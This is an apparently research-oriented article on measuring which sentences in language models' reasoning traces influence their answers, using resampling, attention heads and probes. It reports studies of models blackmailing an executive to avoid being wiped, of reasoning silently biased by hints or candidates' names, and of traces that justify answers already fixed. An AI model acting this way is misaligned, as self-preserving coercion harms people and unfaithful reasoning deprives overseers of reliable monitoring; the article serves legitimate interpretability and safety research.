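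Some of this computation is avoidable. In the base-16 trace, the model always reached the right answer after about sentence 73, so later sentences did not change the outcome. But skipping the second half of a trace saves only about a quarter of the tokens, because rollouts from early sentences are the longest. Spreading the rollouts unevenly saves more. Running ten rollouts at every sentence, then 90 more on each side of the ten sentences with the largest shifts, would take about 7 million tokens, less than a quarter of the full amount. With only ten rollouts per sentence, the first pass could miss a shift of 20 points but would rarely miss one of 60.

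Methods that generate no text use far less compute. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) masks a span of the reasoning and measures how much less probable the answer becomes, which takes one extra forward pass per span. The method is meant for training, where it gives more weight to the spans that matter, and early experiments suggest that a much smaller model ranks the spans in a reasonably similar order. But masking leaves the rest of the trace unchanged. If a later sentence repeats the masked content or states its consequences, the answer will stay probable, so masking, much like forced answering, can miss the importance of early decisions. Measures based on the model's attention also use little compute, but their correlations with resampling in Bogdan and colleagues' data were only about 0.2 to 0.34.

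Another way to reduce computation is to measure the effect of a kind of sentence over many traces, rather than the effect of each single sentence. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, drew only one rollout from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé. The effect of a cluster is the average change in the rate of "yes" decisions after the model writes a sentence from that cluster.

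In all eight résumés, some version of the remark that the model is only deciding whether to *interview* the candidate pushed the decision towards yes, by 1 to 7.5 points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" appeared in traces that ended in a no 99% of the time, but it had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. A reader looking for sentences that occur with rejection would have picked that one first.

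The smaller effects are less trustworthy. Macar and colleagues report that calling a candidate overqualified tends to lead to a "no", but in their detailed results, "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the sentences that most raise the chance of a "yes" for four of the eight résumés, by about one point each. If the model says "yes" about half the time, even a cluster with 1,000 independent occurrences has a standard error of around 2 points, so effects of this size could be chance.

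### When the model repeats what was removed

Models often restate an idea after someone removes it. If someone removes a sentence that identifies a problem, the model may identify the same problem five sentences later and reach the same answer. The removed sentence then appears to have no influence, even though its content had a lot.

Macar and colleagues call this tendency resilience. To measure it, they cut the trace before the sentence, generate a new continuation, and look in it for the closest match to the original sentence. If the match is close enough, they cut again just before the match and repeat. The sentence's resilience is the number of times its content comes back. If the idea in sentence 12 reappears in sentence 20 after the first cut, in sentence 31 after the second, and not at all after the third, the resilience of sentence 12 is 2.

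They then calculate counterfactual++ importance, which uses the same formula but only the rollouts in which nothing like the sentence appears anywhere. Suppose that 60% of rollouts with a certain sentence end in a harmful action. Without it, 80 of 100 rollouts restate the idea later and still cause harm 60% of the time, while the other 20 never mention it and cause harm 20% of the time. The rate of harm over all 100 is 52%, so the ordinary importance is 0.013, hardly more than noise. The counterfactual++ importance, calculated from only the 20 rollouts without the idea, is 0.33.

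This stricter measure can also mislead, because the rollouts that never return to an idea may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, the model may have taken a different approach early on and had no reason to mention the idea. The measured effect of the sentence then includes the effect of that approach. The problem is worst for sentences that nearly state the outcome. A trace that contains no plan to threaten someone will rarely end in a threat, so sentences that state such a plan are bound to score high.

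### Self-preservation in the blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to the blackmail test that Lynch, Wright and colleagues devised for *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in 2025. The model plays Alex, an assistant that handles a company's emails. It learns from the emails that the new chief technology officer will wipe it at five o'clock that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancels the wipe. Before making the threat, they write sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

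Macar and colleagues tested whether such a sentence is the reason for the blackmail. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and drew 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model classified each outcome on a six-point scale, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Content about self-preservation was the easiest to remove in all four models, where it came back about one to four times before disappearing, less often than content in any other category. Removing it entirely had almost no effect, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Sentences in which the model made a plan, such as sending the officer a threatening email, scored higher. All the categories had scored similarly on the ordinary measure.

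The self-preservation scores are lower than the noise expected for a single sentence with 100 rollouts, so they are best read as "no detectable effect". The planning scores are high partly by construction, for the reason given above. The low self-preservation scores are harder to explain away, particularly because the labelling instructions put any plan that stresses survival in that category, which should have raised its score.

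Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences look more like after-the-fact justifications than causes, but they present this as a null finding, not as proof that the models have no drive to preserve themselves. That caution is warranted because the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt whatever the trace contains, so a model could act on them without ever mentioning its survival. The experiment does show that a model's decision may not depend on the most alarming sentence in its trace. Someone judging the model's conduct would still want to read that sentence, but an engineer who trained the model not to write such sentences should not expect the blackmail to stop.

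### Why the replacement should come from the model

In all these experiments the model writes the replacement itself. Earlier researchers often wrote it by hand, which is simpler. Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches by trying to steer models away from blackmail and whistleblowing. At the five most influential points of each trace, they inserted a sentence that, for example, expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. Some of these sentences were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they also had the model write many continuations at the same point and chose those with the intended meaning. They call these insertions on-policy, meaning that the model could plausibly have written them there.

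The borrowed and handwritten sentences had effects close to zero on the final decision. The on-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues explain that an unfamiliar sentence triggers the model's error correction, in which the model treats the sentence as irrelevant or as something it would not have written, and ignores or overwrites it.

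The on-policy sentences also fit the context better than handwritten ones such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could go anywhere. "However, that's speculative", for example, answers a suggestion the model has just made. A handwritten sentence tailored to the context might therefore do better than the ones they used. They also tested insertions written by an AI agent that could see the probability the model assigned to each, but these were still less effective than the model's own.

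The picture is less clear in the text right around the insertion, where Macar and colleagues checked whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan:

| Setting | Ignored, handwritten | Ignored, on-policy | Plan changed, handwritten | Plan changed, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
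| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as on-policy ones, so the large difference in outcomes must arise later, presumably when the model returns to its earlier plan. In mathematics, models ignored handwritten sentences less often than their own. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context, which would help anyone who wants to correct a wrong step by hand and see what follows.

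### Testing whether an error was decisive

Rollouts can also test whether a suspected error is decisive, if they start from a *correct* version of the step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues give their definition as a formula for Who&When, their collection of failed agent runs. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*(*t*) be the run *τ* with the mistaken action at step *t* corrected and everything after it redone. The mistake at step *t* is decisive if

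*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*(*t*)) = 0

Because a model that samples its text succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, a practical test compares success rates with and without the correction. Here is how that might look for the pen trace, with invented numbers:

| Suspected step | Right answers from the step as written | Right answers after correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| 2. 12 × 15 = 170 | 28 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
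| 5. Invented 400-euro rule | 4 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| 6. Discount unused | 2 of 100 | 94 of 100 |

Steps 5 and 6 both pass, and step 5 is the decisive error because it comes first. Step 2 fails because the model usually corrects that mistake without help.

The test uses far fewer tokens than a full map of the trace because it only needs rollouts at the suspected steps. Twenty rollouts on each side are plenty to tell 4% from 95%. At 2,100 tokens each, that is 84,000 tokens per step, or 20 times the length of an average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' sample. A detector could be used to pick five candidate steps, and testing them all would take about 100 times the length of the trace, compared with 7,000 times for a full map.

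The correction has to be minimal. If it also gives the model the next result or a better method, almost any step will seem decisive, even one that didn't cause the error, such as the plan in step 1 of the pen trace. The safest way is to sample new versions of the step from the model and keep one that is correct and otherwise close to the original. Tyen and colleagues did nearly this with PaLM 2, but they accepted any version that differed from the original. Even so, retrying at the marked mistake worked better than retrying at a random step, which is decent evidence that the marked mistakes were often decisive.

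The test is harder to run for agents, because repeating a run means restoring the files, websites and other people's messages as they were at the step in question. The labels in Who&When come from experts who read the logs and judged what a correction would have changed. Automated methods reproduce these judgements poorly. In 2025, the best methods Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried named the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs and the decisive step in only 14.2%. The labels may account for part of the shortfall, since *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* later traced the origin of the failure to a different step in more than half of the runs it examined.

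Some failures have no decisive error, meaning no single step whose correction would rescue the trace. Suppose a trace contains two fatal mistakes, and the model makes the second nearly every time it gets that far. A rollout with only the first corrected will usually fail on the second, and one with only the second corrected will still fail because of the first. An engineer who finds that no single repair works should try repairing two steps together.

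## Using attention to find influential sentences

Resampling a trace can take thousands of times as many tokens as the trace contains. Using attention to find the sentences that matter takes much less compute, because a model already calculates attention whenever it reads or writes text.

A language model processes each token using information from the text so far. Attention gives each token in that text a weight, which determines how much the model draws from it, and the weights add up to 1. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head calculates its own weights. The 14-billion-parameter model that Bogdan and colleagues studied has 48 layers of 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads in all.

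### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues suspected that important sentences would go on drawing attention long after the model wrote them. They looked for heads that concentrate on a few such sentences and called them receiver heads. The procedure is:

1. For each head, average the token weights into a table of sentences. Each cell holds the mean weight that the tokens of a later sentence give to the tokens of an earlier one.
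2. For each sentence, average the cells for sentences at least four places later.
3. Calculate the kurtosis of these averages, and take its mean over all traces.
4. Rank the sentences by the attention they get from the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis.

Kurtosis measures how far a few extreme values stand out from the rest. It is the mean of (*x* − *μ*)⁴ divided by *σ*⁴, where *μ* is the average and *σ* the standard deviation. The kurtosis is about 48 if 2 of 100 sentences each get ten times as much attention as each of the others, and 1 if 50 of them do.

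Here is a receiver head on an invented trace of five sentences, with weights in thousandths:

| Later sentence | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. I'll count the pens, then price them. | 5 | | | |
| 3. 12 × 15 = 180. | 4 | 30 | | |
| 4. 180 × 2 = 360. | 3 | 28 | 4 | |
| 5. With 10% off, that's 324. | 3 | 26 | 3 | 5 |
| Average received | 3.75 | 28 | 3.5 | 5 |

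Every later sentence attends heavily to the plan in sentence 2, which makes a stripe down the column for that sentence. A head that attends mostly to recent text would have its largest value at the end of each row. The real procedure leaves out nearby sentences to focus on links between distant ones, but this example is too short for that.

Heads are fairly consistent in how much they concentrate attention on a few sentences. When Bogdan and colleagues split the problems into two halves, the heads' kurtosis in the two halves correlated at 0.67. The top 16 heads also tend to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But randomly chosen heads correlate at 0.45, so much of this overlap is not specific to receiver heads.

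A sentence's position may account for some of its attention score. Being late in a trace lowers a sentence's score because the same total weight is divided among more sentences, but it also raises the score because late sentences are closer on average to the text that follows them. Bogdan and colleagues saw no sign that these effects invalidate their findings, but their only correction was to leave out nearby sentences.

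Receiver heads attend most to plans, expressions of doubt and checks of earlier work, and very little to calculations. Plans and doubts also score highly under resampling, but checks score fairly low. A reader guided by receiver heads would therefore spend time on checks that seldom change the answer.

The evidence is weaker for the smaller Llama-based model. The same kinds of sentence scored highest, but the differences were clearer with 64 heads than with 16. In the Qwen-based model, the highest-scoring sentences got 1.8 times as much attention as in the base model, which has no reasoning training. The Llama-based model showed no such difference.

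### Removing the heads

To see whether receiver heads matter for reasoning, Bogdan and colleagues disabled them and had the model solve 32 mathematics problems 16 times each. For comparison, they disabled the same number of other heads in the same layers. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference. The results for larger numbers were:

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without random heads |
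|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The gap of almost ten points at 512 heads is statistically significant (*p* = 0.02). But 512 is more than a quarter of the model's heads, and the ranking of sentences uses only 16. The test suggests that heads with concentrated attention are useful, but it doesn't show that the sentences they concentrate on determine the answer.

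An informal follow-up addressed that question more directly by removing 20 receiver heads and measuring counterfactual importance again. Planning sentences became more important and calculations less so, while removing 20 random heads lowered the scores of most categories. However, the test used only one problem and 12 rollouts, split into two groups for comparison. Even with six in each group, chance alone would produce an average score of about 0.17 nats, enough to hide all but large effects. In another model, Qwen3-14B, removing the heads made no significant difference.

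### Blocking attention to one sentence

Attention weights show where a model draws information from, but that information may have no effect on what the model writes. Attention suppression tests for this effect directly. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and ran the rest of the trace through the model unchanged. At each later token, they used the KL divergence to compare the model's predictions with and without the block. They averaged the logarithm of the divergence over the tokens in each later sentence to get a score for every pair of sentences.

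Suppose researchers block the sentence "12 × 15 = 180". If the model becomes much less certain of the number 180 in the next sentence, the two sentences are strongly linked.

Covering a whole trace takes one pass through the model per sentence. For a trace of average length in the sample, the model reads about 600,000 tokens, whereas resampling requires it to generate roughly 30 million.

The method makes two assumptions. One is that changes in the predicted tokens reflect changes in meaning, though the model may just become less certain whether to write "so" or "therefore". The other is that the model still behaves normally when part of its context is hidden, which did not happen in training.

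Suppression also measures a narrower effect than resampling does. Like masking, it leaves the later text in place, so it captures only a sentence's direct effect on each later sentence.

This narrower measure can be more useful for following an argument. In the base-16 trace, resampling picked out sentence 13, the switch to decimal, while suppression linked the first mention of a leading zero, in sentence 12, to the explanation in sentence 66.

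### What a correlation of 0.2 means for the top five

Bogdan and colleagues compared both attention measures with resampling, which they used to measure each sentence's effect on later sentences rather than on the final answer. For the top 64 receiver heads, the average rank correlation within a trace was 0.22. For suppression, the correlation across pairs of sentences was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. These correlations are weak, but they were positive in nearly all of the 20 traces, so the links are probably real.

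Suppose a grader wants to find the five most influential sentences in a trace of 144. Five sentences chosen at random would include 0.17 of them on average. If influence scores and receiver-head scores both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.22, the five sentences with the highest receiver-head scores would include about 0.45 on average, or roughly one for every two traces. A typical sentence among the five most influential would rank about 44th by receiver-head score, so the grader would have to read nearly a third of the trace to find half of them.

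Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, and the highest few could agree more or less closely than this. Noise in resampling also lowers the measured correlation. But even if the true correlation were twice as high, only about one of the grader's five sentences would be among the most influential ones.

The 0.34 for nearby pairs doesn't help with this task because it concerns links between sentences, not their ranking. It is more relevant to finding which earlier sentences a suspect step depends on.

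Shortlisting sentences with receiver heads isn't a good way to save computation on resampling either. Resampling only the top 44 sentences would miss about half of the true top five, so starting with a few rollouts at every sentence is safer.

### Attention in legal reasoning

*Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day training project by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, reports a similarly weak link. Most of the analysis used invented criminal cases in which repeated attempts produced different verdicts. The most influential sentences usually recalled facts of the case, whereas in mathematics they had been plans and doubts.

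The average attention a sentence received correlated at only 0.23 with its causal importance. Attention went mainly to recent text, and most of the influential sentences received less than average. The sentence with the verdict didn't attend to them more than to other sentences either, except in a few hand-picked cases. The correlation uses average attention, so it doesn't test receiver heads. The project was also small, and its authors say they may have had too little data to detect a stronger link.

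They report very little overlap between the top sentences under different measures and contrast this with the high correlations in the original work. But correlations of around 0.2 would also produce very little overlap at the top, so the two results are consistent.

Another of their results shows how blocking methods can mislead. They deleted sentences from a trace and measured the change in later predictions. Deleting a sentence about the legal threshold for drug possession strongly affected a sentence 16 places later, but both begin with "The prosecution says" and mention the threshold, so the model may have been copying the wording. Deleting facts from the indictment likewise had the strongest effects on sentences that restated those facts.

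### Learning which heads to trust

Instead of choosing heads by kurtosis, a researcher can learn from experiments which ones predict influence. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, call their version AT2. It gives a sentence *i* the score

score(*i*) = Σ *θ*(*h*) × *A*(*h*, *i*)

where *A*(*h*, *i*) is the attention that the response gives to sentence *i* through head *h*, and *θ*(*h*) is a learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, they take 2,000 examples, block random halves of the text 32 times in each, and record how the probability of the response changes. This costs about 64,000 passes through the model. Scoring a new trace then takes less than half the time of a single pass.

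AT2 was tested on several tasks, including the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model. One test removed the five highest-scoring parts of the text and measured how much less probable the response became. AT2 did better than a plain average over attention heads and about as well as methods that need many blocking experiments on every new example. It worked about as well when trained on a general set of reasoning problems as when trained on the task itself.

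AT2 is a better choice than receiver heads for picking five sentences from an open model's reasoning when the question is which text supports a particular response. Like suppression, it learns from blocking text, so it also captures only direct effects.

### Removing the sentences that get little attention

Several recent methods use attention to decide which text a model doesn't need. *Think Clearly* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) interrupts the model every 200 tokens with an instruction to stop and summarise. The method measures how much attention the end-of-reasoning marker gives to each step, then deletes tokens in the least attended steps from the model's working memory. It then removes the instruction, and the model continues reasoning.

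With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 57.9% to 63.4%. Nearly all the gain came from three small contest sets, where, judging from the percentages, the model solved about ten more problems out of 100. The method probably does little harm, but this is weak evidence that it improves reasoning.

*Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a grader can read only part of a trace. The researchers removed steps from traces and checked whether detectors became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions. They give the percentage chance that a detector ranks a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so guessing would score 50.

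| Steps the detector gets | Detector that uses internal states | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 68.6 | 50.4 |
| Random selection | 63.2 | 47.1 |
| Selection by attention | 80.5 | 59.7 |
| Learned selection | 87.3 | 61.1 |

The learned selection uses attention as its training signal. Choosing steps by attention clearly beats choosing at random, and it also beats using the whole trace. But one of four older selection methods that don't use attention did slightly better than plain attention with all four detectors tested. The second detector, which is more like a grader who reads text, improved only from chance to about 60.

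Fang and colleagues also found that when a trace repeats a point, the answer attends more to the later version, so the earlier one is safe to remove when judging the answer. But this makes mistakes harder to trace, because attention from the answer would lead to the last repetition of a false claim instead of the step that introduced it.

Results also depend on where the attention comes from. *CRISP* (2026) reports that the final answer draws mostly on the marker that ends the reasoning, which has gathered information from the important steps. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that this marker gets very little attention in three distilled DeepSeek models, and that the answer draws substantially on the reasoning itself. The two papers use different models and average attention differently, so anyone using a new model should check both the marker and the reasoning.

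*ThoughtFold* (2026) uses attention only to rank steps for removal. It then deletes a candidate step and keeps the deletion only if the model can still reach the right answer. This check is sensible because attention is only weakly related to causal importance.

### Influence is not error

All these methods look for text that the model used, but a model can rely heavily on a correct sentence. Errors may also get little attention. Receiver heads give calculations low scores, so a reader guided by those scores would tend to skip steps where arithmetic errors can occur.

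A model's internals can contain information about errors, but extracting it takes a different method. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on a model's internal states to predict whether a trace was correct. On the same scale as the table above, it scored 95, while a classifier that used only the text scored 59. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) similarly separates right from wrong traces using the outputs of certain attention heads. Both methods are trained on traces already labelled right or wrong, and both results are for whole traces, so they would not identify which step a grader should read.

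Using attention also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. A user could run the text through an open model instead, but the attention would show how that model processes the trace, not how the original model wrote it. A trace of 4,200 tokens produces about 17 billion attention weights in a model with 1,920 heads, so it is best to compute them one layer at a time, average each layer's weights into the sentence table, and then discard them.

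Attention is most useful after a detector or a reader has found a suspect step. Suppression can then show which nearby sentences the step drew on, and the grader can read those first when looking for the source of the mistake.

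## Traces in which no single step decides the answer

Error detection, resampling and attention can all rank the steps of a trace, but a ranking puts some step first even when no step matters much more than the rest. No step stands out when many sentences each move the answer slightly, or when the model's answer is fixed before it writes most of the text.

### A hint that acts a little at a time

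Macar and colleagues studied the first kind with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of general and academic knowledge. They gave each question to a 14-billion-parameter model 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they picked one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Such traces are called unfaithful because they leave out something that influenced the answer.

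Ordinary resampling can't show how much of the hint's influence the reasoning text carries, because the hint stays in the prompt and affects every new continuation. Macar and colleagues therefore copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt with the same question but no hint, and drew 100 rollouts. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end of the trace. If the hinted answer becomes more common as more sentences are included, the copied text must be causing the increase.

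The hinted answer became more common, usually gradually and without a jump at any one sentence. The model without the hint did not immediately abandon the reasoning it had been given.

Every chosen trace finishes with the hinted answer, so the curve has to end near 100% and only its shape is informative. Averaging could make 40 sudden jumps at different places look like a smooth climb, so Macar and colleagues also plot ten of the traces separately. It would be useful to check whether the curve climbs just as gradually for unhinted traces that happen to reach the same wrong answer.

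The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, also appeared 30% less often across all the generated traces when the model was given a hint. No detector can flag second thoughts that are absent from a trace, and a grader who reads only one trace can't know that they are missing.

Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. They think the model really does reason about the question, but the hint biases a series of small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The alternative is that the model adopts the hinted answer and then invents a justification. They point out that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which is easier to explain if the model is still reasoning about the question.

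*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that such traces are hard to catch by looking for gaps in their logic. It argues that nudging could produce some harmful behaviour but not complex scheming, so unfaithful traces do little to undermine monitoring. That may be right about elaborate plans, which a model would probably have to write out, but it gives little help to a grader deciding whether a particular verdict was biased.

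### Why no sentence passes the threshold

Suppose a model gives answer B in 20% of rollouts from the bare question. It then writes thirty sentences, each of which raises the probability of B by one to two percentage points, with an average of 1.5. After all thirty, the probability of B has risen 45 points to 65%, making it the most likely answer. A grader who flags every sentence with an effect of at least 10 points should flag none.

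With 100 rollouts on each side of a sentence, the measured shift has a standard error of about 7 points, so in practice the grader would flag about three of the thirty sentences because they passed the 10-point threshold by chance. A second run would flag different ones. Measuring a 1.5-point shift reliably would take about 8,500 rollouts on each side. The total shift of 45 points is easy to measure, since it is about seven standard errors with only 100 rollouts at the start and 100 at the end.

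Counterfactual importance makes the problem worse because, when a shift is small, the score grows roughly with its square. A single sentence that raised B from 20% to 65% would score 0.43 nats. Thirty sentences that each raised it by 1.5 points would have the same combined effect on the answer, but they would score about 0.0005 nats each, or 0.015 in total. Each of these small scores is about a twentieth of what chance alone would produce with 100 rollouts. Adding up the importance of the sentences in a trace therefore doesn't show how much the text as a whole mattered.

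Reading the top five sentences wouldn't help much either. Even if the grader could identify them and each was worth the full two points, they would account for 10 of the 45 points.

### The same résumé under different names

The résumé study described earlier, in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates, looks for small influences across many traces. The study varied only the name at the top of each résumé, to suggest a Black or white, female or male candidate. Models' traces almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason, so a grader searching for explicit bias would usually find nothing.

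Macar and colleagues compared the traces for the Black woman and the white man, the pair with the largest difference in decisions in earlier research. Sentences that appeared more often for the Black woman tended to push the decision towards an interview. The correlation of 0.25 was statistically significant but weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation among the clusters of similar sentences.

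They then estimated how much of the name's effect on the decision passes through the kinds of sentence the model writes. For each résumé they fitted a regression with sixteen kinds of sentence as possible intermediate steps. On average these accounted for 77.5% of the effect, and the result was significant for five of the eight résumés. The regression uses no resampling, so it can't establish that the sentences caused the decisions. If one of the sixteen kinds states the decision, it would account for much of the effect without explaining it.

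Still, the two results suggest that the bias works through ordinary remarks. In one trace, the model might write that a candidate's last role was more senior than this one, which could be a fair comment. A grader can see that it is part of a bias only by comparing, across many traces, how often the model makes such comments about candidates with different names.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

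The second kind of trace is common when the question is easy for the model. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They tried to predict each model's final answer from partial traces in three ways:

1. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.
2. They cut the trace short and made the model answer at once.
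3. They gave the partial trace to another language model, which reported the answer if the text had committed to one and "N/A" if it hadn't.

On MMLU, the first two methods were accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared the slopes of the accuracy curves for the probe and the monitor. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so GPT-OSS showed a fair amount of early commitment even on hard questions.

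They call such reasoning performative. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answers a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigns over 90% probability to one option before the model has written anything. The model then writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction doesn't change.

"Performative" may suggest more pretence than the evidence supports, because someone who knows an answer and checks it anyway would produce much the same pattern. The monitor also had instructions to wait until the text committed to an answer, so the gap depends on when that happened, and an attentive reader might have guessed the answer earlier.

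Whether a model commits to an answer early depends on the model as well as the question. When Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU questions through smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's early predictions were less accurate. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A rule for skipping text that works for a large model could therefore fail for a small one on the same questions.

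### What happens when the trace stops at commitment

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied what the text written after commitment contributes. They tested nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, and used the logit lens to detect commitment. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, then converts the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the outputs of earlier layers, which gives a rough view of the prediction as it forms.

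At the end of each step, Li and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps.

Of the mismatches that Li and colleagues' detectors found, 58% were steps at which the signals disagreed and the probability changed by less than 0.02. They call these confabulated steps and interpret them as text written after the model had committed to an answer. In one trace, the model has to name the fastest of five runners. The probability of the right name is 0.97 after the first step, and the model then takes ten more steps, all correct, to calculate the runners' speeds.

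But the definition also covers steps where the text has already mentioned the right answer, perhaps as one option among several, while that answer's probability stays low. So the 58% can't be read as the share of mismatches that come after the model has committed to an answer. Li and colleagues also report that the committed answer never changed during confabulated steps in 314 traces. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a step that changed the answer would normally have changed its probability too.

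Their intervention tests are more informative. In 2,088 traces, they cut the text at a confabulated step and asked the model for the answer. Its accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut the same trace at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than when they cut it one or two steps away. The benefit over a nearby cut was about 8 points on two sets of logic puzzles, but it was absent on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, where the model often has to compute the answer as it goes.

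This shows that the answer was often available at the cut, but not that the rest of the trace was useless, because the test compared different cuts with each other and not with the finished trace. The test also favoured the confabulated steps, because Li and colleagues chose the confabulated step in each trace where the correct answer had the highest probability.

A second test kept the whole trace but replaced one step with text of the same length from another trace. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. The difference is statistically significant, but both effects are small. In these traces, the model could usually answer correctly even when an arbitrary step contained irrelevant text. PrOntoQA, a set of logical deductions in which each step relies closely on earlier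 ones, was an exception. Replacing a confabulated step there lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

The logit lens also has a weakness, which an example from Li and colleagues shows. A model has to find the smallest value of an expression. In step 2 it proves that the value is at least 16, and the lens gives the answer 16 a probability of 0. In step 3 the model writes that the minimum is therefore 16, and the probability jumps to 1. The important inference is in step 2, but the probability rises only when the model is about to state the result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may detect commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

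### Whether a reader can see early commitment

Li and colleagues also had three language models label each of 300 traces with one of five kinds of mismatch. The majority label matched the label from the activations in only 24% of cases. The researchers take this as evidence that early commitment is hard to see in the text.

The paper gives several reasons for caution. The judges chose one label per trace, while the detectors label individual steps. Many steps fit more than one category, and there were no human reference labels for these traces. It is also unclear how much the judges saw, because the main text says they had only the trace, but the appendix says they also received summary signals from the activation analysis.

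The judges' labels weaken the argument further. In 82% of cases they chose "premature convergence", which means the model settled on its answer at least two steps before stating it. So they usually reported early commitment, and much of the disagreement was over which of two related labels to use. The 24% figure is weak evidence of how often a careful reader would miss an early commitment.

### The search for a point where the text stops mattering

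If a model settles on its answer partway through, there might be a typical point after which a grader can stop reading. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for one by inserting errors. They took short, regular solutions, changed one step (for example, "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32") and deleted everything after it. They then measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell:

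effect = 100 × (*m*(clean) − *m*(corrupted)) / |*m*(clean)|

Here *m* is the margin between the model's score for the right answer and its highest score for any other answer. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the effect is −50, so the model became more confident in the right answer after the corruption.

They call the step with the largest average effect the reasoning horizon (they exclude the first step) and report that it falls consistently at 70–85% of the way through, after which further steps contribute little or even do harm. Their detailed results are less regular:

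| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 8 | Step 6 (75%) | Step 5 (63%) | Step 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets | 12 | Step 11 (92%) | Step 11 (92%) | Step 9 (75%) |
| Logical deduction | 16 | Step 16 (100%) | Step 16 (100%) | Step 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons lie between 70% and 85%. For two models on logical deduction, the horizon is the last step, so no unimportant text follows it.

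The design also makes a small effect hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues point out that it could mean the model doesn't rely on that step, or that the earlier steps were already enough. They used 100 examples per task, small models, and solutions without the backtracking found in long reasoning traces. The results don't justify telling a grader to skip the last 15% to 30% of a trace.

One of their findings bears on early commitment. Gemma was right on 99% of the logical deductions, but corrupting the solution increased its margin by about half on average, so it did not get the right answer from a straightforward reading of those steps.

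### Sharp turns and late corrections

Many traces do have a step that stands out, such as the switch to decimal in the base-16 problem. About a fifth of the mismatches that Li and colleagues detected were large shifts in the answer's probability with no matching change in whether the text had stated the answer.

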